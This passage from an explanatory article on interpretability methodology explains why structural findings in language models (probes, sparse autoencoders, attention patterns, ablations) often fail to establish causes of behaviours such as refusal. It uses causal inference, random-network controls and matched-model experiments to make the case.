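# Inferring an AI model's behavior from its internal structure

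## What it takes to explain a behavior by a structure

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network while it produces an output. Most of this research is on large language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can read every number stored in such a model and record every number it computes. They sometimes notice something unusual, such as a few values thousands of times larger than those around them, or a cluster of internal states that appears whenever the model declines a request. They often then propose that this structure is why the model is safe, easy to correct, or good at learning from examples.

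Here, a structural feature is anything researchers observe in a model's architecture, weights, activations or attention patterns, rather than in its outputs. A behavioral trait is a stable tendency in what the model does, such as refusing harmful requests or responding to correction. Explaining the trait by the feature means making a claim about what would happen to the trait if someone changed the feature, which in many cases nobody has done.

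### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the list at each token separately. Both parts add their results to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the stream after layer ℓ is

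$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h′ is the stream once the attention part has added its share. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual components. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, count this additive flow among the main reasons why transformers lend themselves to internal study.

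The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head assigns attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one, to the tokens it can draw on. It then averages vectors from those tokens using these weights, projects the result, and adds it to the stream. The grid of weights for a given text is the head's attention pattern.

The word "weights" more commonly means the numbers in a model that are set during training and stay fixed afterward. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer for a given input, so they change with every prompt. Attention weights also change with every prompt, despite their name.

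A single entry in an activation is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look at combinations of entries. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which some property of the input or output appears to vary. One simple way to find a direction is to average the activations for French text and subtract the average for English text. A new activation's position along this line gives a rough score for how French the text is.

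A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from a model's activations, without changing the model. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and turns the sum into a prediction.

Probes need labeled examples, so they find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. That is, h ≈ Dz, where h is the activation, D is the dictionary and z is a list of coefficients that are almost all zero. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a dictionary eight times as wide has 32,768 entries, of which perhaps 32 are active at any one token. Training minimizes reconstruction error and either penalizes or caps the number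 of active entries. Researchers then read the texts on which an entry is active and name it, for example "legal language" or "flattery".

These dictionary entries are usually called features, but here we call them "SAE features" to distinguish them from structural features in general. Heads and layers exist by design, whereas *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, calls features "hypotheses about variables used by the model".

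### The inference and where it starts

Written out, the explanation looks like this:

1. Models with structural feature S tend to show behavioral trait B, and models without S tend not to. (Often there is only one model, which has both.)
2. There is a plausible route by which S could produce B.
3. So the model shows B because it has S.

The "because" in the conclusion implies that changing S while holding the rest of the model fixed will change B. Neither premise implies this. The second gives only a plausible route from S to B, and anyone who has already seen S and B together can usually think of one. The first premise may be enough for somebody who only wants to forecast B. But whether changing S would change B matters to a developer who plans to build S into the next model, or to rely on S under conditions nobody has tested.

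Four kinds of observation can lead someone to explain a model's behavior by its structure, and the most visible is architecture. Some models replace the standard MLP with a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, and others use attention variants that save memory. If such a model also refuses more reliably than its competitors, the cause may be its training rather than its design, because models with different architectures almost always come from different teams, which use different data and safety training.

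Other claims start from the weights, or from outliers among the activations, such as the very large values known as massive activations. Without running the model, an analyst can decompose a head's weight matrices and learn what information the head can move. *Structural Evidence*, an online guide to kinds of interpretability evidence, explains that if a head's weights make a computation impossible, the head does not perform it, whatever other measurements suggest. But a head may have the right weights for a computation and never receive an input that calls for it.

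Jain and Wallace found in 2019, in work cited by Barez and colleagues, that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance, even though attention patterns look like a record of what the model used. One reason is that a head multiplies each attention weight by a vector taken from that token and sums the results, so a large weight on a token whose vector is close to zero contributes almost nothing. Attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a great deal of attention but carry little meaning, are an example of how misleading the pattern can be.

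The remaining starting point is geometry, meaning the directions, clusters and distances in activation space. For example, safe and unsafe requests might form two well-separated clusters, or a single direction might track refusal. Barez and colleagues point out that even if a direction steers a model toward or away from refusal, it may not be the only way the model encodes refusal, or the whole of it.

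### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has given the standard account of why observation alone can't answer every causal question. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation indicates about another. For example, customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention concerns the effect of an action, such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. Counterfactuals concern how a particular case might have turned out differently, such as whether my headache would have stopped without the aspirin.

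Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Sales records cannot settle the question about price, because customers may have been reacting to whatever caused past price rises as well as to the rises themselves. Experiments cannot generally settle the question about the aspirin, because nobody can rerun the same afternoon with the same patient but without the tablet.

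The notation shows the difference between the lower two levels. Let y be the model's response, 1 if it refuses and 0 if it complies, and let h be an activation. Then p(y | h) is the share of refusals among prompts that produce h, while p(y | do(h)) is the share of refusals when an experimenter overwrites the activation with h and lets the rest of the computation run. In the first case, h occurs with the prompt's words and the activations at other tokens that normally accompany it, and these can affect the response without going through h. Overwriting the activation makes its value independent of them.

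If h were the complete state of a layer at every token, the two quantities would be equal. Later layers receive nothing else, so how the state came about doesn't affect them. The quantities differ because researchers nearly always measure less than the complete state, perhaps one token position, one head or one direction.

### Refusal at each level

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which argues that interpretability claims should be stated in the language of causal inference, uses refusal as an example at all three levels. At the level of association, a researcher collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused, and checks whether the activations h at some layer predict the label y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If they do, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model may not represent refusal there, and the layer may not compute it. For example,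 if most of the refused prompts are about weapons, a layer that encodes only the topic would predict refusal fairly well, even if the model computes refusal elsewhere.

At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces the activation with a chosen value and compares the resulting refusal rate with the ordinary one. A difference shows that changing this activation changes refusal under the conditions of the test. Joshi and colleagues note that it does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, since others may also produce refusals, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

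The counterfactual question concerns a single failure, such as a jailbreak that worked. The researcher asks which change to the activation would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer applies only to that run. To extend it to other prompts, the researcher needs a model of how the relevant variables depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues hold that experiments on activations seldom reach this third level, and that most claims phrased as counterfactuals are claims about interventions. This seems too strict for raw activations. Unlike a patient's headache, a language model's run can be repeated with the same prompt and the same random numbers while changing a single activation. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. The question "Would the model have refused if it had classed the request as harmful?" has an answer only if someone has established which activations, if any,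 amount to classing a request as harmful.

The same analysis applies to the field's other tools. The table summarizes Joshi and colleagues' comparison of what each method establishes with what its users tend to conclude.

| Method | Level | What a positive result supports | What people often conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Association | A classifier can extract the property from the activations | The model represents and uses the property |
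| Sparse autoencoder | Association | This dictionary reconstructs the activations from few entries | These are the model's own concepts |
| Automatic description of an SAE feature | Association | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text | The feature is the concept in the description |
| Saliency map (scores for how strongly the output reacts to each part of the input) | Association | The output is sensitive to this token, for this input | The token matters to the model in general |
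| Ablation (removing a component's contribution) | Intervention | Removal changes the behavior on the tested prompts | The behavior runs through this component alone |
| Activation patching (copying an activation from one run into another) | Intervention | The copied activation is enough to shift the output | This is the mechanism |
| Steering (adding a direction while the model generates text) | Intervention | The direction gives some control over the behavior | The model encodes the concept along this direction |

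Papers often move from the third column to the fourth. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims with the level of the method behind each, and found that 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supports. The figure falls to 47% if phrases like "the circuit" are treated only as names. Language models did most of the labeling. The study measured wording, so it doesn't estimate how many of the claims are false.

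Even an experiment that intervenes on a model supports one causal explanation over its rivals only under certain conditions, which statisticians call identification assumptions. Activation patching, for instance, assumes that the copied activation does not trigger another, normally inactive pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want authors to state these assumptions openly, as economists do. They found no section devoted to them in any of ten well-known interpretability papers, and no sign of one in 30 more. The second result is weak evidence because the coders of those 30 worked from titles and abstracts.

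### A worked example of confounding

Suppose developers give 50 models long safety training and another 50 short safety training. Of the long-trained models, 45 have structure S, and 90% behave well whether or not they have S. Of the short-trained models, 5 have S, and 10% behave well whether or not they have S. The example is constructed so that S has no effect on whether a model behaves well.

| Safety training | Has S | Models | Expected number that behave well |
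|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Yes | 45 | 40.5 |
| Long | No | 5 | 4.5 |
| Short | Yes | 5 | 0.5 |
| Short | No | 45 | 4.5 |

A researcher who records only S and behavior finds that 41 of the 50 models with S behave well, so P(good | S) = 0.82. Of the 50 without S, 9 behave well, so P(good | no S) = 0.18. The difference is large and statistically significant.

Now somebody sets S by hand in all 100 models and changes nothing else. The long-trained half still behaves well 90% of the time and the short-trained half 10% of the time, so the overall rate is 0.50. Removing S from every model also gives 0.50. Pearl gives the general formula for a case like this one, where a third variable z (here, length of training) influences both of the others:

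$$P(\text{good} \mid do(S)) = \sum_z P(\text{good} \mid S, z)\,P(z) = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.50$$

The observed rate differs only in that it weights each group by its share among models *with S*, which is 0.9 for long training and 0.1 for short. This gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A larger sample would not help, because two populations can produce the same data and differ only in something the researcher did not measure. In a second population, training might affect behavior only through S, with S itself raising the rate of good behavior from 18% to 82%. The researcher would record the same 0.82 and 0.18, but setting S by hand would now give 0.82.

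Recording training length would expose the problem here, since S makes no difference among the long-trained models or among the short-trained ones. But this comparison depends on the five long-trained models without S and the five short-trained models with it. Real studies often cover ten models or fewer, so those groups may be empty. The comparison also assumes that training length is the only common influence. Pearl notes that in this three-variable case, the data cannot confirm or refute that assumption.

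### Rival explanations

In the example, long training is a *common cause* of the structure and the behavior, which are otherwise unrelated. A common cause can also occur inside a single model, when an early layer detects something in the prompt that affects both a later activation and the response. Across different models, many common causes are possible, because developers who differ in one respect tend to differ in others, including data, model size and the amount of testing before release.

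A structure may also be a *by-product* of the mechanism that produces the behavior. After the computation that leads to a refusal, a model's activations will differ in many ways from those of a compliant run, and some of these differences have no further effect. Barez and colleagues describe such "leftover" information from earlier processing, which a probe can read although no later computation uses it. Elazar and colleagues reported in 2021 that how well a probe extracts a property does not correlate with how much the property matters to the model's task. The link between a by-product and the behavior is real and may be very reliable, but changing the by-product would not change the behavior.

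Some associations are *chance findings*. Suppose an analyst compares five safe models with five unsafe ones by checking 32,768 SAE features, each of which is present or absent in each model at random with equal probability. Any one feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being present in all the safe models and absent from all the unsafe ones. About 32 features will fit that pattern, and each will look like a perfect marker of safety. Joshi and colleagues cite a well-known warning from neuroscience. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for the number of comparisons, found regions that appeared to respond to pictures of people.

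Finally, the structure may be an *effect of the measuring tool*. A flexible enough probe can compute a property from other information in the activations, or memorize its training examples. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If the probes score 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, the result reveals very little about the model. SAEs raise a similar doubt, since the features they find depend partly on the size of the dictionary. Lin and Liu describe experiments in which Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Heap and colleagues obtained high scores for automatic feature descriptions even on untrained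 transformers with random weights.

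## Does the structure also appear in models that lack the supposed cause?

The easiest way to test a structural explanation is to look for the same structure in a system that lacks the supposed cause. The dead salmon whose brain appeared to respond to pictures of people was such a system. Because a dead fish can't respond to pictures, readers could see that something had gone wrong before anyone explained the statistics.

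Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that AI research now has the same problem. They use "dead salmon" for any case in which researchers run a complete analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation. Saliency maps, probes, SAEs and even some methods that intervene on the network have all yielded plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In their view, an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate inferred from a finite sample of its computations, so researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against a null hypothesis, for example that the same method would do equally well on a network with random weights.

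Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the apparent brain activity in the original dead salmon study. The harder cases in neural networks are effects much too large to be chance but no larger than those in an untrained network. Here AI researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists, because they can repeat the whole analysis on a copy of the network with the same architecture but random weights.

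### Randomizing the network

The test needs a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher computes the score for the trained network and for B randomized copies, and then calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty copies are enough for the usual 5% threshold. If none of them matches the trained network, p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

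Méloux and colleagues tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomized copies for each. In one task, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they didn't significantly beat the probes on the randomized copies at any layer. Random layers scramble their input without erasing it, so "awful" and "superb" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with which sentiment. In the later layers, the probes on the trained model did somewhat better than those on the randomized copies, and a sample larger than 1,000 sentences might have made that difference significant.

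For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomized copies. For geography, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open model. This time they kept the trained embeddings (the numbers that represent each token before the first layer) and randomized the layers above. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So training the layers made location easier to read at the end of the network. But most of the information the probe used was already in the embeddings, and a comparison with guessing would have attributed all of it to the layers.

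Researchers can randomize other things as well, and each choice tests a different claim.

| What the researcher changes | What it suggests if the result stays the same |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Architecture and input are enough to produce the structure |
| All the weights except the embeddings | The structure was already in the embeddings |
| The weights of one block of layers | The training of that block contributed nothing |
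| The orientation of the activation space, by a random rotation | The result does not depend on particular neurons |
| The labels | The probe can fit almost anything |
| The amount of training, by using an early checkpoint without the behavior | The structure is not sufficient for the behavior |

Some of these tests provide no evidence for certain claims. For example, a rotation cannot change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, so passing the rotation test is no evidence that a property is linearly decodable.

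Hewitt and Liang check probes with a control task, which replaces the real labels with random ones. Each word keeps the same random label in every sentence, so a probe can get the labels right only by memorizing each word's label. A control task therefore tests the probe, while a randomized network tests what training contributed. A probe may pass one test and fail the other. For example, a probe too simple to memorize random labels could still read locations from Pythia's embeddings, and its success would not be evidence about the layers above them.

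Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks a low bar. A structure that passes this comparison comes from training, but the model may not use it.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

SAEs are trained without labels, so checking them requires randomizing something else. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. As another control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token got a different input each time.

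A language model then wrote a description of each SAE feature from texts that activated it. Using only this description, it judged whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. For the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model. Only the noise control scored near chance.

Part of the reason may be that text is already sparse, since any one word or topic is absent from most passages. Suppose a token's embedding is x = Dz, a sum of a few entries from some dictionary D. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix W gives

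$$Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z$$

This is the same short list of coefficients z with a new dictionary, WD, so an SAE can recover z as easily as before. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear networks preserve sparse structure too, and may even sharpen it. They leave open whether preservation or sharpening matters more in transformers.

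The scores did distinguish trained from random networks in the smaller models, and so did a count of how many different tokens activate a feature. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while most features in random models stay limited to one or a few tokens. The paper claims only that a high average score for the descriptions is poor evidence that SAEs have learned something from trained models, not that they have learned nothing.

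Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the SAE instead of the transformer. Each entry in an SAE's dictionary has a direction, which training normally adjusts. In one version they chose these directions at random and kept them fixed during training. In a looser version, training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). On activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, constrained SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a city without disturbing others.

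The looser version still leaves the directions a lot of room to learn. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions almost always have a similarity close to 0. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to about 0.6. On the single-feature test, however, fixed and trained directions both scored 0.70 at one setting. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

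The same researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many each of four types of SAE recovered. When all features were equally common, three of the types reproduced about two thirds of the variation but recovered almost none of the features (in one case, 3 of the 3,200). The fourth recovered nearly all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth type recovered 43% and the others 7–9%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a model uses. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

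### Matched models and the dispute over attention

A randomized network lacks everything that training produced, so it can't show which part of the training or design was responsible. To find that out, researchers need a matched control, a model that lacks only the supposed cause. A 2019 dispute about attention was largely about what counts as a fair match.

Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks (an older design than the transformer) with an attention layer. Besides the weak correlations described earlier, they found that for many inputs they could substitute very different attention weights and get almost the same prediction. They argued that if two incompatible patterns lead to the same output, neither can be the reason for it.

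In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights one input at a time and left the rest of the network alone, so no trained model had produced those patterns. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models instead. Some had to spread their attention evenly over the text, and on several datasets these did almost as well as the originals, so learned attention explained little there. Others learned to give the original predictions with different attention patterns, but these patterns were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler classifier. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

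Neither paper supports inferring importance directly from an attention pattern. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply shows that attention matters more for some tasks than for others, and that training a model with uniform attention is a simple way to test how much it matters for a given task.

### Models that reason in hidden states

Matched controls have since overturned the interpretation of two striking patterns in latent reasoning models. Most reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in words, as a chain of thought. A latent reasoning model feeds its own activations back in instead. It reads the question x, takes the final activation at the last position, and uses that as its next input:

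$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here F is the transformer, h is a hidden thought, and g either leaves the thought unchanged or applies a small learned function to it. After a set number of thoughts, the model answers in words. Nobody can read the thoughts directly, so researchers have looked for patterns in them.

Hao and colleagues interpreted a pattern in their latent reasoning model, Coconut, as breadth-first search, a procedure that examines everything at one distance before going further. Coconut's training replaces written reasoning steps with hidden thoughts in stages. The researchers gave it puzzles made of statements like "every A is a B", which form a graph, and asked about categories several links apart. After each thought, they made the model continue from the word "Every" and recorded the probability of each candidate category at the corresponding distance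 from the start. The probability was first spread over several candidates, then became concentrated on those that led to the answer.

The other pattern looked like a scratchpad. Shen and colleagues trained a model, CODI, to compress written reasoning into hidden thoughts. When they passed its hidden thoughts on arithmetic problems through its output layer, the resulting tokens often matched intermediate results from a written solution.

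In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained both models from GPT-2 small, with up to six thoughts, along with several controls. The most important control, the pause model, has the same input format and staged training as Coconut, but its thought positions hold learned placeholder tokens, so no activation is fed back as input. If feedback produces the search, the pattern should be weaker in the pause model, but the next table shows that it wasn't. "Spread" is 1 when the probability is even across the candidates and 0 when it all falls on one.

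| Thoughts so far | Spread: Coconut | Spread: pause model | Top candidate correct: Coconut | Top candidate correct: pause model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 63.8% | 65.1% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 65.1% | 64.9% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 63.2% | 71.6% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 92.9% | 97.3% |

Another control kept the feedback but disrupted the order of the training stages by drawing 30% of the training steps from a stage other than the current one. This reversed the trend, with the top candidate correct 90.7% of the time before any thoughts and 70.9% after four, although the model solved almost as many puzzles as Coconut. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the training schedule than on feedback. Ordinary GPT-2, which had none of this training, gave the candidates almost no probability, so the measurement alone does not produce the pattern.

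The scratchpad interpretation was also poorly supported. Intermediate results were readable at 41.5% of CODI's thought positions but at 62.1% of the pause model's, even though the pause model solved far fewer problems (26.4% against 41.8%). In CODI, results were readable about 70–75% of the time at every other position and under 1% of the time in between. A weaker version of this alternating pattern appeared in Coconut and in a GPT-2 that had learned only from written reasoning and never had hidden thoughts. The order of CODI's results didn't fit a scratchpad either. Its first thought matched the first written step 64% of the time, but its third thought matched the third step only 15% of the time.

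We cannot infer from the pattern that feedback causes it. Coconut may still search, and the pause model might too, using its layers instead of feedback.

Whether the thoughts affect the answers is a separate question, which Aswal and colleagues tested by removing them all and measuring accuracy again.

| Model | Graph puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
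| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, disturbed schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut lost one answer in 500 on the graph puzzles, where the search pattern was clear. Its success there does not depend on its thoughts, so the pattern cannot explain that success. On arithmetic, its accuracy fell by 28 percentage points, so the thoughts do matter for that task.

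How the thoughts matter is still unknown. They might store intermediate results, as in the scratchpad account, or give the model extra steps of computation whose contents look nothing like a written solution. They might also only supply a format that the model was trained to have before an answer. Removing every thought takes away all of these at once, so it can't show which one matters. The readable results can't show this either, because they were most common in the pause model, which lost only 5 points. The gain for Coconut with the disturbed schedule is also hard to interpret. That model may have been trained on written reasoning throughout and gone back to it when the thoughts were removed.

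Attention was no better a guide. On the graph puzzles, the pause model directed considerable attention to its thought positions, but removing them did not hurt its performance.

When Aswal and colleagues repeated the work with Llama-3.2-1B, a larger and newer model, the pause model again reproduced the search pattern. CODI's regular rhythm disappeared, but removing its thoughts still cut its arithmetic accuracy from 44.6% to 23.5%. CODI therefore still depended on its hidden thoughts without the pattern that was supposed to explain that dependence. Both models are small by current standards, and each was trained on one task at a time, so larger latent reasoning models may use their thoughts differently.

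### Differences that come from the tool

The patterns in the Coconut experiments were real, whatever caused them. A comparison can also mislead if the tool itself makes a structure appear in one place but not another.

The size of an SAE's dictionary can have this effect. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Reconstruction of the activations improves when an added feature carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and worsens when the SAE already had that information, because it is then counted twice. The larger dictionaries contained features of both kinds. Failing to find a concept with a small SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

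A larger dictionary may merge concepts as well as cover more of them. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can cover them with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Training rewards sparsity, so it favors the nine, even if the model handles color and shape separately. Leask and colleagues found a feature for Einstein that they could break down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

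Comparing two models brings a further problem. To find out what chat training adds to a model, researchers use a crosscoder, an SAE with one dictionary for two models. Each feature has a single activation strength f but two directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model. If the base direction shrinks to length zero, the feature counts as "chat-only", and it is tempting to conclude that chat training created the concept. With d for the lengths of the two directions, the usual score is

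$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d_{\text{chat}} - d_{\text{base}}}{\max(d_{\text{chat}}, d_{\text{base}})}\right)$$

A score of 0.5 means that the feature is equally strong in both models, and features above 0.9 count as chat-only.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traced many chat-only features to the penalty that keeps the standard crosscoder sparse. For each feature, the penalty is proportional to f(d_chat + d_base), which causes errors in two ways.

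The penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, f = 1, and the penalty is half the total length. Minimizing (1 − d)² + 0.5d gives a chat direction of length 0.75, while minimizing (0.25 − d)² + 0.5d gives a base direction of length 0. The score is then 1, so the concept looks unique to the chat model. Without the penalty, the score would be 0.875, which is below the threshold.

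The penalty also does not discourage the crosscoder from splitting a shared concept in two. One shared feature adds f(d_chat + d_base) to the penalty. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same texts add f·d_chat + f·d_base, which is the same amount. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with both features pointing in exactly the same direction.

To detect both errors, they measured how much each supposedly chat-only feature helped reconstruct the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the standard crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B were not specific to the chat model. They then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalizing their size, so that splitting a concept takes up two of the allowed features instead of one. This crosscoder marked fewer features as chat-only, but more of them passed the check,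 including features for false information, for personal questions to the model, and for several triggers of refusal.

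## Removing a component: ablation

Aswal and colleagues performed an ablation when they deleted Coconut's hidden thoughts and counted how many puzzles it still solved. The method resembles the study of brain injuries, in which doctors infer what a region does from what a patient can no longer do. Unlike doctors, researchers studying a language model can choose which part to remove, restore it, and repeat the test on thousands of prompts.

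The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a component, such as an attention head, a whole layer or a single neuron (one of the units inside an MLP).
2. Choose a measure of the behavior. This could be a refusal rate, accuracy on a test, or the logit of the correct next token, which is the score the model gives that token before it turns scores into probabilities.
3. Run the model on a set of prompts, but replace the component's output with some other value and let all later layers recompute.
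4. Repeat step 3 with the same number of randomly chosen components, preferably from the same layers.

If Y is the measure, a is the component's normal output and ã is the replacement, the effect of the ablation is

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(a = \tilde{a})]$$

The random baseline matters because almost any damage can make a model perform worse. Suppose that removing ten supposed "refusal heads" lowers the refusal rate from 95% to 60%. If removing ten random heads from the same layers lowers it to 62%, the model is sensitive to damage in those layers, and the ten heads are not special.

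### What to put in the component's place

Researchers cannot simply leave a gap, because later layers need some input. They usually choose one of three replacements.

| Replacement | What it assumes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | An output of zero is the same as no contribution | Later layers may depend on an output that is never close to zero |
| The component's mean output over a set of reference prompts | The mean carries no information about the behavior | The mean may be a value the component never produces, and it keeps whatever the reference prompts have in common |
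| The component's output on another prompt (resampling) | The other prompt differs in the respect that matters | The replacement brings in information from the other prompt, and results vary with the choice of prompt |

Zeroing a component's output is the simplest option and the most likely to push a model outside its normal range. If a component's output always lies between 9 and 11, only the variation around 10 carries information about the prompt. Zeroing also removes the constant 10, which later layers received on every input during training, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to what the component does.

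Zeroing also disturbs the rescaling step that the first section left aside. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the consequence for a head with nothing after it except this step. Let L be the logit of the correct token and d the head's direct effect, meaning the part of L that comes straight from the head's own output. If the replacement contributes about zero, then

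$$\Delta L \approx \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)L - \frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

With L = 10, d = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda measured S/S′ for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most. It was above 1 for 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been adding to it. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or keeping the divisor at its original value.

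How much information an ablation removes also depends on the replacement. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes each replacement as a dose on a single scale. Suppose a neuron's output is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The neutral point is the midpoint, 4. If the neuron's mean over a dataset is 5, replacing 6 with the mean leaves half of the signal for "true" in place. Replacing it with 0 overshoots, since 0 is twice as far from the midpoint as 2, the value for the false statement. The rest of the model then receives unusually strong evidence for "false", and the researcher may mistake the result for the effect of having no evidence.

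### What a drop in performance shows

If removing a component hurts a behavior much more than removing random ones, the component is necessary for that behavior under the conditions of the test. Those conditions include the prompts, the replacement value and the state of the rest of the model. For example, an attention head may be necessary for refusing requests in English but irrelevant to refusing them in French.

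Knowing that a component is necessary for a behavior also doesn't tell us what the component does. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, note that removing a head can shift the inputs to a later MLP layer enough to break its neurons, even if the head plays no meaningful role in the task. Testing unrelated abilities helps detect such general damage, but an effect limited to one behavior can also be misleading.

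In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. They disabled its roughly 3,500 transistors one at a time and checked each time whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling many of the transistors had no effect, and disabling many others stopped all three games, but disabling some stopped only one.

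Transistors implement small general-purpose operations, such as parts of an adder, and a given operation may matter in one game and not in the other two. The usual logic of lesion studies would mislabel a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong as a "Donkey Kong transistor". The effects were real and exactly repeatable, but Jonas and Kording argued that an account of the chip organized by game would be wrong, because the chip isn't organized that way. Calling a head a "refusal head" because it is necessary for refusal risks the same mistake. The head might detect questions, or carry the topic of the request to the end of the prompt.

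### When removal changes nothing

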